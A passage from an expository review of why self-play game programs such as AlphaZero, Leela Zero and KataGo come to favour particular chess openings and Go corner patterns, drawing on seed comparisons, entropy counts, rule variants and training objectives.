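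R(s, a) = Rπ(Φ(s), a)

for every situation s that the policy visits and every action a that it might choose in s. A matching condition covers what happens next. A π-Markov representation can sometimes do with less information than any Markov one, but it comes with no guarantee once the agent leaves its usual path.

The Frozen T-Maze shows how this can go wrong. An agent starts at one end of a small maze, sees a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one and -0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location and can remember earlier observations, but it sees the signal only at the start. After some training, it settles on two short routes, an upper one for green and a lower one for purple. From then on, it can tell the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal.

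Suau and colleagues tested the agents in the same maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which made them slide from the upper route to the lower one or from the lower to the upper. They trained the agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, and averaged the results over ten seeds. At first the agents improved both with and without ice. Once they had committed to their routes, their scores fell on the ice but stayed high in the ordinary maze. The scores fell because the ice had broken the link between location and colour, and the agents were no longer using the signal.

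More varied experience helped. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored experience, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only the latest 10,000, they got worse unless they kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. PPO agents also coped when random actions replaced 20% of their own.

An agent that sees everything at once can have the same problem. In another of these small worlds, the agent always sees its row and column, but it can learn to ignore its row because its usual route never enters the bottom one. PPO agents did badly when a diversion forced them into the bottom row.

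The main line of the Berlin Defence shows how policy confounding might arise in chess. Black's king recaptures on d8 when the queens are exchanged, and so can no longer castle. If nearly every self-play position with a black king on d8 came from this line, a network could learn to treat the king as safe there whether or not the queens are gone. It is not known whether anything like this happens in AlphaZero. Suau and colleagues worked only with small grid worlds and made no claim about more realistic settings. Noise and random early moves give self-play programs some protection by varying their games. However, the network trains only on positions from games actually played, not on the many side lines that the search examines. Opponents have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into unusual positions, but that alone does not show that policy confounding was the cause.

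A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), connects the problem to the choice between equally good options. It compares agents trained in the same small worlds on either the total reward expected after an action or the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average for the situation as the agent represents it. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on total reward settled on one path for each colour and largely ignored the colour signal away from the start. Agents trained on the advantage kept using several equally good paths, paid attention to the signal throughout and coped with the ice.

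The advantage has this effect because it shrinks for actions the agent already takes almost every time. In one example, an agent has to fetch a key before opening a door. As the policy improves, the advantage of walking to the door with the key falls from 0.305 to 0.006. Walking there without the key is by then very rare, but its advantage goes from −0.695 to −0.994, so the agent still learns from its few mistakes to check for the key. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks. AlphaZero's policy learns from visit counts and uses neither signal, so the experiment does not show how self-play would affect it.

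### Habits as stored sequences

A move might also recur because it belongs to a sequence that the program has stored and reuses to save effort. Éltető and Dayan (2023) built a planner on this principle in *Habits of Mind*. It combines tree search with a model that learns which actions have tended to follow one another in the planner's own past solutions. The search chooses among actions by the score

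w/n + c · √(ln N / n) + h · p(a | earlier actions)

where w is the number of wins in n tries of the action and N is the number of simulations from the position before it. The last term is the habit. It depends on how predictable the action is after the actions leading up to it, and h sets its weight. When the model is confident about what comes next, it also offers the search a whole sequence as a single step. The search then jumps over the positions in between without considering any alternatives there.

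Éltető and Dayan tested the planner on a puzzle in which it had to fill a silhouette with four blocks. In some silhouettes, two or three of the blocks always appeared together in the same arrangement. After 19 training puzzles, the planner could place such a group in one step. With a budget of 50 positions per puzzle, this habit made it no more accurate than ordinary tree search. When the researchers cut the budget to 12 positions and then to 8, 5 and 1, the planner did better than ordinary search on silhouettes that contained a familiar group, but not on the others. When the same blocks could be placed in several equally correct orders, the planner preferred the familiar one.

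A high policy probability in AlphaZero also saves effort, by directing simulations towards a few moves. But AlphaZero's bonus for a favoured move shrinks with every visit, whereas the habit term stays the same however often the search tries the action. In the experiments h was 5, while the share of wins cannot exceed 1, so a strong habit could outweigh a poor record. The sequence model also learned from the planner's past solutions, good or bad, while AlphaZero's policy learns from visit counts, which the search's value estimates have already influenced. Finally, AlphaZero runs a new search before every move instead of committing to a sequence in advance, which would hardly be possible in chess because the opponent moves in between.

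The clearest difference is that the habit term depends on the preceding actions, whereas AlphaZero's policy depends mainly on the position. Chess lets us separate the two because different move orders can lead to the same position. For example, the Ruy Lopez also arises after 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 3. Bb5. If a program played 3...Nf6 because it had stored the usual sequence, the unfamiliar order should weaken its preference. A network whose only input is the current board must give the same probabilities for both move orders. AlphaZero's network also receives the last few positions, so a change in its policy would show that recent history matters, but not that the network had stored a sequence.

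## Counting openings and patterns across games and training

The formulas for search and training show how a preference could grow during self-play. Researchers have studied how preferences actually grew by counting moves, either in the games a program played at different stages of training or in the policies of its checkpoints. Most of these studies date from 2017 to 2024. Newer work has focused on measuring playing style and on errors in the counts.

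### AlphaZero's first moves

White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and an untrained network gives each a probability of about 5%. When McGrath and colleagues gave successive AlphaZero checkpoints the starting position, the policy stayed close to this even spread for about 25,000 of the million training steps. It then shifted quickly towards 1. d4 and 1. e4. The rise of 1. e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rose from 20% to 80%. After 1. e4 e5, the policy took up both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as fast as it had adopted it.

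The random games with which training began cannot explain the delay, because training had used up their million positions before step 250. McGrath and colleagues point instead to the value of the pieces, which the network learned mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. They find it plausible that a sound opening brings a tangible advantage only once a program knows what the pieces are worth. The order of events fits this explanation but does not test it. The figure of 25,000 also depends on the training settings, and the researchers expect it would have changed if the self-play games had switched to the newest network more or less often.

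Human players' first moves became more varied over time, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues took human games from the ChessBase database, the earliest played in Valencia in 1475. Nearly all the earliest games open with 1. e4. Over the following centuries 1. d4 became more common, and later so did 1. c4 and 1. Nf3.

### The range of first moves in bits

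Entropy puts a number on this narrowing:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of first move a, and the sum runs over all 20. If the moves are equally likely, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If a program always opens with the same move, H is 0. The effective number of moves, 2^H, is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

| First moves | Entropy in bits | Effective number of moves |
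|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlphaZero network | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

If players used only two moves, an entropy of 0.33 bits would mean they chose one of them in 94% of games.

AlphaZero's policy learned from searches with added noise, so it keeps some probability on every move. These small probabilities raise its entropy considerably, so having a higher entropy than modern grandmasters does not necessarily mean that it favors a wider range of openings. Suppose a policy divides 90% of its probability evenly among four good moves and 10% evenly among the other sixteen. Its entropy is 2.67 bits, or 6.4 effective moves. Without the sixteen, it would be 2 bits, or four moves.

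The human figures have a different problem, because they pool many players. If four people each always open with a different move, their pooled entropy is 2 bits even though each person's is zero. The sample also changes over time, with only 135 games from before 1800 and the games from after 1970 coming from the highest-rated players. The opposite directions of change are therefore better evidence than the entropy levels.

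In the original AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues counted openings in the program's self-play games. They plotted how often each of the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database occurred as training went on. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played them frequently. A list drawn from human games can show that a program rediscovers human openings, but it omits any opening that the program favours and people ignore. Silver and colleagues also played 100-game matches against Stockfish starting from each of these openings. AlphaZero won every match, so success against Stockfish does not explain why it would play one of them more than another.

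### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues drew up two timelines of the joseki, or corner sequences, that AlphaGo Zero played during a three-day training run of 4.9 million games. The first gives the hour at which each of five human joseki first appeared. The second gives five sequences that were each the most frequent corner sequence at some stage, whether or not people play them. After 10 hours the most frequent was a weak corner move. After 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner by placing a stone on the third line from both edges, diagonally beneath an opposing stone on the 4-4 point. Human professionals also play this joseki, but AlphaGo Zero later played a new variation more often.

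The first appearance of a sequence is weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero preferred it. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of self-play, for a total of 100,000 corners. A sequence with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any one corner has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a round. None of the five human joseki on the first timeline ever exceeded a frequency of 0.4%.

### Corner patterns in Leela Zero's games

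Leela Zero is an open-source Go program that follows AlphaGo Zero's method (it is a different program from Leela Chess Zero). Its developers published millions of its self-play games, so outsiders could count patterns themselves. The most detailed count is 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games*, an amateur study on a Go website. It uses up to 1,000 games from each of about 110 successive versions of the program, the last from March 2018.

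A pattern in this study is an arrangement of 2 to 12 stones in a 9-by-9 corner of the board. It must occur in at least two versions, and no stone outside it may touch a stone inside it. Because a Go board is symmetric, an arrangement can appear in eight placements, or 16 when Black and White swap colours, and the study counts all 16 as one pattern. A pattern's frequency is its share of all the patterns found in a version's games.

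The most common pattern overall was a stone on the 4-4 point with an opposing stone on the 3-3 point. It hardly occurred in the first third of the versions, then rose suddenly, and at its peak made up about 5% of all patterns. By the latest version it had fallen to third place, according to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*. The most common pattern in that version was the knight's-move approach, a stone played a knight's move away from an opposing stone on the 3-4 point.

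The replies to the invasion also changed. The hane, a simple reply that bends around the opposing stone, appeared about a third of the way through the versions, peaked at about two thirds and then declined. A knight's-move reply became popular only at about three quarters, and in the latest version it still ranked 24th, behind the hane at 7th.

Corner enclosures, in which a player adds a second stone to secure a corner, also rose and fell in frequency. The one-space enclosure, which leaves one empty point between the two stones, jumped to 2% of patterns in one version, dropped, recovered and then slowly declined. The two-space enclosure became more common during that slow decline, and 361points suggests that it may have replaced the one-space enclosure. The knight's-move enclosure of a 3-4 stone, the most popular enclosure among people, spiked once, briefly.

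361points' *How Does LeelaZero Use Two Stones* reports that use of the knight's-move enclosure of a 4-4 stone also peaked and then declined. The author guesses that opponents had begun to invade at the 3-3 point so early that the player rarely had time for the second stone. If so, the decline may have had nothing to do with a loss of preference for the enclosure.

Any count of patterns can mix up preference with opportunity in this way. Suppose a program starts on the 4-4 point in 80% of corners and the opponent invades half of those corners at the 3-3 point, so that 40% of all corners contain a 3-3 invasion. If 4-4 stones later drop to 40% of corners, invasions drop to 20%, even though the opponent still invades half of the corners with 4-4 stones. Leela Zero's later versions started more often on the 3-4 point, which by itself would reduce invasions and increase approaches to 3-4 stones.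 To separate the two effects, a researcher can divide the number of invasions by the number of 4-4 stones that were open to invasion.

### Pattern size and the order of moves

*Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, an earlier study by the same author, sorin, counted only patterns of exactly ten stones, five of each colour, from 46 versions. Three ways of playing out the 3-3 invasion stood out. One belonged to older versions and disappeared, another arrived later and also faded, and a third became very common in the second half. The later study counted patterns of two or more stones, and there the invasion itself was a single pattern whose frequency rose once. Both counts are correct, because small patterns combine games that continue differently, while large ones split one decision among many rarer patterns.

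A corner pattern also leaves out the rest of the board. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* notes that AlphaGo Zero has no separate knowledge of joseki and chooses each move according to the whole position. It may therefore face quite different decisions in two identical corners.

None of these counts records the order of the moves. 361points assumes that the pattern with stones on the 4-4 and 3-3 points usually comes from an invasion, but it also arises when a player puts a stone on the 4-4 point above an opposing 3-3 stone. 361points' *Patterns With One Stone Of Each Color* describes a harder case, with opposing stones side by side on the 4-4 and 3-4 points. One player may have attached a stone to a 4-4 stone from the corner side, or to a 3-4 stone from above. Leela Zero did both, and a count that ignores colour can't distinguish them.

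Counting move sequences instead of positions avoids this but causes the opposite error. A search for the usual move order of the Ruy Lopez misses every game that reached the opening from 1. Nf3.

Many of Leela Zero's patterns matched AlphaGo's. On the forum where the earlier count appeared, sorin wondered whether these were truths about Go that people had missed or by-products of the training method. Bill Spight, another member, suspected that early accidents mattered. For example, the rule for scoring unfinished games at the start of training might push a program towards a style that later versions would build on. The counts fit both explanations because the two programs learned by nearly the same method. Later data are even harder to interpret because Leela Zero also used the network of Facebook's program ELF from May 2018, as 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*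 notes.

### Frequent positions and Zipf's law

In English text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This pattern follows Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same pattern in how often AlphaZero programs reached different board positions in self-play. In Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to complete a line, α was between about 0.8 and 1.0.

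Human chess and Go openings also follow Zipf's law, and Neumann and Gros attribute this to the branching of the game. Suppose a game has seven equally likely moves in every position, and different moves never lead to the same position. The starting position appears in every game played, each position after one move appears in a seventh of them, and each position after two moves appears in 1/49. In a ranking by frequency, the positions after one move take places 2 to 8, those after two moves places 9 to 57, and those after three moves places 58 to 400. Each time the frequency falls by a factor of seven, the place in the ranking rises by about the same factor. Neumann and Gros also had programs play Connect Four and Pentago at random, and the law appeared again in a smoother form. A few opening positions will therefore dominate the record of any program, even one that chooses its moves at random.

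How often a position occurs affects how accurately the network evaluates it. Neumann and Gros measured this in Connect Four, where a solver can calculate the true result of every position. The error in the networks' value estimates was smallest in the most frequent positions and tended to grow as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the frequent positions come early in the game, and the solver needs far longer to work them out. If chess is similar, the value estimates of a program that nearly always plays the Berlin would be a poor guide to whether the alternative 3...a6 is better.

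Positions that occur often are not always important. In Oware and checkers, captures gradually empty the board, so games that began differently often end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks evaluated these endings better than smaller networks did, but they evaluated openings worse and played worse overall. Neumann and Gros suspect that learning the endings displaced what the networks had learned about openings, but leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem.

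### Deliberate randomness and small samples

Self-play games contain moves the program would not choose in a match. Some later versions of Leela Zero still invaded at the 1-1 point, the very corner of the board, about once in 250,000 patterns. 361points attributes this to the randomness added to the first 30 moves of training games.

Changing the temperature can change a count greatly, even when the network stays the same. If a search splits its visits 55% to 45% between 3...Nf6 and 3...a6, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.05 raises the share of games with 3...Nf6 from 55% to 98%. Neumann and Gros saw the same effect across whole games of Connect Four. At temperatures below 0.05, the programs kept repeating a few popular games. Positions from those games made up 75% to 90% of all positions visited.

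Training games can also start from positions other than the normal one. In Braun's chess program, half the games start after zero to eight random half-moves, with each number equally likely, and most of the others resume from positions in earlier games. Only about one game in 18 starts from the normal position with the program choosing the first move. A count of first moves across all the games would therefore mostly reflect how the games were set up.

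Small samples also introduce errors. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* describes a position that came up in about five of the program's 20 published games against an earlier version, AlphaGo Lee. If the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

Comparing how well openings score takes more games than most people expect. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had Stockfish play itself at three reduced strengths, starting with each of ten assigned first moves. The most successful was 1. e4 at the lowest strength, 1. d4 at the middle one and 1. Nf3 at the highest, but statistical tests found no reliable evidence that the best opening depends on the player's strength.

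Each first move had 290 games at each strength. A win rate of 45% over 290 games has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the likely differences between reasonable openings. In simulations where the true win rates varied with a standard deviation of three points, the opening with the highest observed win rate was actually the best only 44% of the time. The move 1. d3 looked weak in the first set of games. New games did not confirm this, although the follow-up could easily have missed a small weakness. Draws rose from 1.1% of games at the lowest strength to 16.2% at the highest, so an opening's win rate could fall without the opening becoming any worse.

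### Recognising a player by their moves

If players have stable habits, it should be possible to identify them from their moves. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) tested this by training a separate model to predict the moves of each of 400 human players. Given a set of 100 complete games, the model that predicted the moves best belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time. With only ten games, and without the first 30 half-moves of each, accuracy fell to 11%. Using only serious mistakes gave 98.9% accuracy, slightly higher than using all the moves.

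*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the separate models with one network that can compare players it was not trained on. Given 100 games by an unknown amateur and 2,844 candidates, it identified the right player 98% of the time. A much simpler method, which only tallied five of the player's opening moves in each game, was right 93% of the time. Most of these amateurs were recognisable from the openings they had memorised. When both methods were given only the moves from move 15 onwards, the network was still right 86% of the time, while the tally's accuracy fell to 24%.

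Later moves still reflect the opening. The network's descriptions of strong players, based only on play from move 15 onwards, grouped them by their favourite first move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White into those that began with 1. e4 and those that began with 1. d4. On average, the network's descriptions of a player's two sets of games differed as much as its descriptions of two different people. The personal style the network detects is therefore partly the kind of position a player steers towards.

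Top players are harder to tell apart. The network, which had trained on amateurs, identified only 31% of them from move 15 onwards. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) train a separate small language model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, and note that styles at this level largely overlap.

Recent work measures style as a distance between two distributions of moves. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no moves in common. If one program answers the Ruy Lopez with 3...Nf6 in 90% of games and 3...a6 in 10%, and another has those percentages reversed, the divergence is 0.53. For splits of 55–45 and 45–55, it is 0.007.

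Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, applied this measure to 16 champions of the twentieth century. They reduced each move to a cell on a 15-by-15 grid and compared how different players' moves were distributed across it. The distance between two sets of games by the same champion was at most 0.069, while the distance between sets by different champions was at least 0.101. Champions from similar periods tended to be closer, so the measure may partly reflect the opening theory of the time.

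Sogliuzzo and colleagues also built models to imitate the champions. Adding search reduced the share of moves that matched the champion's from 45.5% to 26.3%, but improved the average divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. Search may have made the models' play more like the champions' in general character, but the researchers acknowledge that it may just have smoothed out the distribution.

Comparing players by their games mixes differences in their choices with differences in the positions they reached. For programs, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to give two policies the same positions and compare their move probabilities. Averages can also hide differences between players. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that a player who is accurate in simple positions can have the same average accuracy as one who is accurate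 in difficult positions, because the average doesn't reflect when the good moves came.

Successfully identifying a player shows only that the player's choices are regular enough to predict. The three programs that play 2. Qh5 for different reasons would have zero distance between them in any set of positions where they play the same moves.

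## Retraining with a different seed, objective, rules or data

Counting moves can show that a program prefers one reply to another, but only for a single training run. To find the cause of the preference, researchers can retrain the program with one factor changed and see whether the preference returns. Training a strong program takes a lot of computation, so few such comparisons exist, and most rely on one run of each version.

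### The Ruy Lopez in four training runs

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the seed. After a million training steps, they gave each network the Ruy Lopez position with Black to move and recorded its policy.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (the Berlin Defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
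| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Two of the four runs gave nearly all the probability to the Berlin and the other two gave it to 3...a6, so the Berlin's average probability of 48.7% describes none of the networks. The two moves' combined share was between 93.5% and 94.8% in every run. Training reliably narrowed Black's choice to these two replies, but chance determined which one became dominant.

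The rules, network design and settings cannot explain why the second run prefers the Berlin, because the first run had the same ones and prefers 3...a6. Imitation of people cannot explain it either, because AlphaZero trained on no human games. And if one reply were clearly better, all four runs should have found it.

Chance can determine which move a network settles on only when the moves are close in value. In the earlier calculation for self-play, a real or mistaken advantage of 0.01 raised a reply from 50% to 90% in nine rounds, and different seeds can produce mistakes in opposite directions. If 3...a6 lost a pawn, a network would need a much larger and more persistent mistake to settle on it.

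Measuring how close two replies are can take many games. If half of all games end in draws, an experimenter needs about 78,000 games with each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. Small samples can miss even a decisive difference. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column. Flick and colleagues used the game to check their method, with a weak program playing both sides and ten games per column in each run. The centre column had the best results in only 20 of 29 runs.

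Four runs are also too few to establish how often training leads to the Berlin. Two of the four led to it, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

They also leave open whether each network's favourite has become the better move for that network through practice. An experimenter could test this by making each network play both replies in many games. Training could also give each network practice with the reply it plays less. In Braun's chess program, some self-play games restart from an earlier position where the search found several plausible moves, then follow a branch the original game did not take. If a preference persists because the network lacks practice with the alternative, such restarts should weaken it.

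The seed controls several sources of randomness, and the comparison does not separate their effects. An experimenter could make several copies of one checkpoint from about 25,000 steps, before the openings settled, and continue training each with different random choices. If some copies ended up preferring the Berlin and others 3...a6, the initial parameters could not have determined the preference.

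### What the runs have in common

The networks' choice of reply varied, but their general knowledge of chess developed in much the same way. McGrath and colleagues tested when and where human concepts such as threats and material became readable from the network's activations, then repeated the tests on a second run and found very consistent results. If the paper numbers its runs in the order of the table above, one of these two networks prefers 3...a6 and the other prefers the Berlin.

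A likely reason for the contrast is that material affects nearly every game. A network that misjudges the value of a rook loses games of every kind, so training corrects the error whatever the seed, whereas choosing one sound reply to the Ruy Lopez over another makes almost no difference to its results. But two runs are too few to show that concepts always develop in the same way, and the researchers tested only for concepts they had chosen beforehand.

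*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compares five models, trained from different seeds, in another game, where players discard coloured cards and give each other hints about them. It measures each convention's strength as a gap in percentage points. In the common kinds of play, the variation between seeds was small, at 3% to 9% of the gap once the researchers had allowed for sampling noise. The large differences all occurred in kinds of play that made up at most 0.87% of the total. In one of these, the gap ranged from 13.9 points in one run to 44.8 in another.

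Rare situations provide little training data, so chance has a larger effect. This explanation is less convincing for the Ruy Lopez, one of the most common openings in chess. The near-equality of the two replies seems to matter more there.

*Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) studies chess agents that evolve over generations, which is quite different from how AlphaZero trains. Differences between the study's ten seeds accounted for 81% of the variation in how often an agent's moves matched another engine's. The agents lost their distinctive behaviour within 7 to 13 generations when their opponents used the same model as they did. The paper suggests that self-play like AlphaZero's may also suppress variety. The four AlphaZero runs support this only in part. Each network became narrow, with more than 85% on one reply, but the networks did not all favour the same reply.

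### Playing to win or to win by more

When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played moves that lost points. In 2017 it won a game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Human players often try to keep a large lead for safety, so the moves looked like mistakes.

The training objective may explain why AlphaGo gave up points. Its value estimates came from games labelled only as wins or losses, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. Suppose one move gives a 95% chance of winning with an expected lead of 10.5 points, and a safer move gives a 98% chance with an expected lead of 1.5. On the scale from −1 to +1, these moves are worth 0.90 and 0.96. A program that maximises its chance of winning will play the safer move and give up nine points of expected lead.

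Indifference to the margin could also produce such moves without making the win any safer. If two moves both win 99.9% of the time, the objective does not favor the one that keeps more points, and the choice will depend on small errors or the policy. It then resembles the choice between 3...a6 and the Berlin. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether the moves that lose points make the win safer.

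KataGo has a different objective. Wu wanted the program to be useful for analysing human games and for games in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, so its search adds a term for the score:

utility = result + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final lead in points, and b is the width of the board. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 for the remaining 17. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead its network predicts from the current position. The arctangent is steep near this lead and flattens on both sides, so the formula favors small, likely gains over gambles on huge ones.

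In the example above, with x₀ at 10.5 on a full-sized board and c at 0.4, giving up nine points lowers utility by about 0.11 (ignoring uncertainty about the final score). A drop of 5.6 percentage points in the chance of winning would lower it by the same amount. The safer move raises that chance by only three percentage points, so KataGo would choose the move that keeps the larger lead.

The formula shows that a program can learn from self-play without ignoring the margin. KataGo also differs from AlphaGo in its network, its training data and the way it varies the rules, so comparing the two does not show how much of AlphaGo's behaviour came from its objective. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of two-day training runs in which Wu removed one component at a time. Without the extra training targets that teach the network to predict the score and who will own each point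 on the board, the program reached 1,139 Elo points instead of 1,329 for the same amount of computing. Wu measured playing strength in these runs, not how often the program gave up points.

Alternatively, a program may lose points because it plays the endgame badly. Changing the komi, the points that White receives for moving second, could test this. If Black is ten points ahead, the experimenter can raise the komi until the lead is half a point. A program that gave up points because they did not affect the result should now hold on to them, whereas one that misjudged the endgame should go on losing them. KataGo, with the score term in its search switched off, would suit this test because its network receives the komi as an input and has trained with many different values.

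### Rewarding players for being different

An objective can also reward variety directly. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network. An extra input identifies the player, so the network can produce ten different policies for the same position.

One player, player 0, learns only from the results of its games. The other nine also receive a bonus for reaching positions unlike those of their most similar teammate:

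bonus = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′)

Here φ is a list of numbers that records where the pieces stand and who may still castle. ψ is the player's average of this list over its games, ψ′ is the teammate's average, and d is the distance between the two averages. The product φ · (ψ − ψ′) is high when the current position is more typical of the player than of the teammate. When d reaches ℓ, the bonus falls to zero and the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond ℓ, the bonus changes sign and pulls the two players back together.

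The players developed different styles. Player 5 tended to advance the pawn in front of its kingside knight and put a bishop behind that pawn, while player 3 castled late and sometimes on the queen's side. Zahavy and colleagues gave the ten players 3,233 opening positions and counted how many different moves they chose in each. The average was 1.26 with one simulation per move, 2.45 with 400 and 1.65 with 100,000.

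With a single simulation, a player relies almost entirely on its policy, and in most positions the ten policies favoured the same move. The variety appeared mainly when the players searched with 400 simulations, the number used in training. The search counts the bonus as well as the expected result, so the bonus was still steering the players towards different moves. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the variety may be specific to the number of simulations used in training, or that there is less room for variety at very high levels of play.

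The team was also stronger than an AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. In matches from 74 openings, player 0 alone was about 30 Elo points stronger. Player 0 was the strongest player overall but was not the best in any single opening. The advantage rose to 50 points when the researchers chose a player for each opening based on its other games from that opening. The 50-point advantage therefore depends partly on already having results from the same openings.

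These results count against the idea that a strong program must settle on one move in each opening. They do not explain why an ordinary AlphaZero settles on the move it does, because ordinary training does not include the bonus. Changing only the seed also produced some useful variety. When Zahavy and colleagues treated three ordinary AlphaZero runs as a team, the team solved more chess puzzles than a single run did, although three attempts at a puzzle would help any solver. They had the resources to run three seeds only for a smaller, faster version of the experiment, and the full version, with ten players, used one seed.

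### Chess under other rules

If a preference depends on the rules of chess, changing the rules should change it. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) retrained AlphaZero from scratch under nine variants of the rules, using the same settings each time. In their run with the normal rules, the program strongly preferred the Berlin. White's main answer to the Berlin is to castle on the fourth move, which moves the king to safety and brings a rook into play.

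Without castling, AlphaZero no longer so strongly preferred any one line after 1. e4. Tomašev and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of the next 20 half-moves under AlphaZero's policy and converting it into a number of equally likely sequences. After 1. e4, banning castling raised this number from 20 billion to 810 billion. After 1. Nf3, it fell from 6.75 trillion to 2.16 trillion, so the ban did not make the program's play more varied in general.

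The program's main line without castling began 1. e4 c5, which avoids the Ruy Lopez. The experiment links the strength of the program's preference for the Berlin to castling, but it does not show which use of castling matters. The ban takes away White's fourth move in the Berlin, but it also affects most other lines of the Ruy Lopez. It also removes one of the Berlin's drawbacks, which is that Black normally loses the right to castle.

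Other rule changes shifted the first move. In Torpedo chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, the policy put 66% of its probability on 1. d4, compared with 38% under the normal rules. A difference between seeds is unlikely to explain this, because 66% on one of twenty moves means the entropy of the first move is at most 2.37 bits, whereas the three runs of normal chess that McGrath and colleagues measured had between 2.76 and 3.02 bits.

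A larger shift is harder to interpret. When pawns could move only one square at a time, four quiet pawn moves (1. d3, 1. e3, 1. c3 and 1. h3) received 60% of the policy, compared with 13% in normal chess. But this rule makes 1. d4, 1. e4 and six other first moves illegal, so the remaining moves must share their probability. If those eight moves held 78% of the policy in normal chess, deleting them and rescaling the rest would raise the four quiet moves from 13% to about 60%, even if the program's preferences among the remaining moves had not changed.

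Tomašev and colleagues also compared whole openings using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less likely one policy's typical move sequences are under another policy. Each bit of divergence halves their likelihood, on average. They drew the sequences from whichever rule set allowed fewer moves, because the divergence is infinite if a sequence is illegal under the second policy's rules. The table gives their results for 20 half-moves, converted to bits.

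| Change to the rules | Divergence from normal chess |
|---|---|
| Stalemate counts as a win | 3.7 |
| Players can capture their own pieces | 7.6 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 10.3 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 17.2 |
| No castling | 19.0 |
| Pawns can advance only one square | 29.3 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 35.0 |

The order makes sense, since a rule about stalemate should matter least in the opening. But the table lacks a comparison between two runs with the same rules and different seeds. The four runs of McGrath and colleagues suggest how large that difference might be. In the Ruy Lopez position alone, the second run diverges from the first by 3.7 bits, as much as the stalemate rule produces over an entire opening. This divergence would count only in games that reach the Ruy Lopez, but other positions could add to it. Chance might therefore account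 for much of the smallest figure in the table, though hardly for the largest.

The same problem affects the Berlin result. Tomašev and colleagues' run with normal rules preferred the Berlin, but another seed might have preferred 3...a6. Testing whether a rule change affects which reply networks come to prefer would take many runs. If half the runs preferred the Berlin under the normal rules and none did under the new ones, a standard test could detect the difference with ten runs of each kind, but not with four. The loss of a strong preference for any line is better evidence of a rule change's effect, because all four of McGrath and colleagues' networks strongly preferred one reply or the other.

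Researchers sometimes train several seeds, but usually to measure playing strength. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) trained five seeds of each of its AlphaZero-style agents in chess and in Go on a 9-by-9 board. It entered every checkpoint in one tournament and reported the average, lowest and highest Elo ratings. Two networks could have the same rating but opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez, so the ratings don't show whether the seeds led to different move preferences. The saved checkpoints could show this if someone recorded their policies in a set of opening positions.

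### Leela Zero before and after ELF

Training data can change partway through a run. In early May 2018, the Go program Leela Zero began using the network of ELF, a stronger program from Facebook. In its first match, ELF's network running in Leela Zero beat Leela Zero's best network of the time 402 games to 29. 361points examined the corner patterns in Leela Zero's own games from the following weeks.

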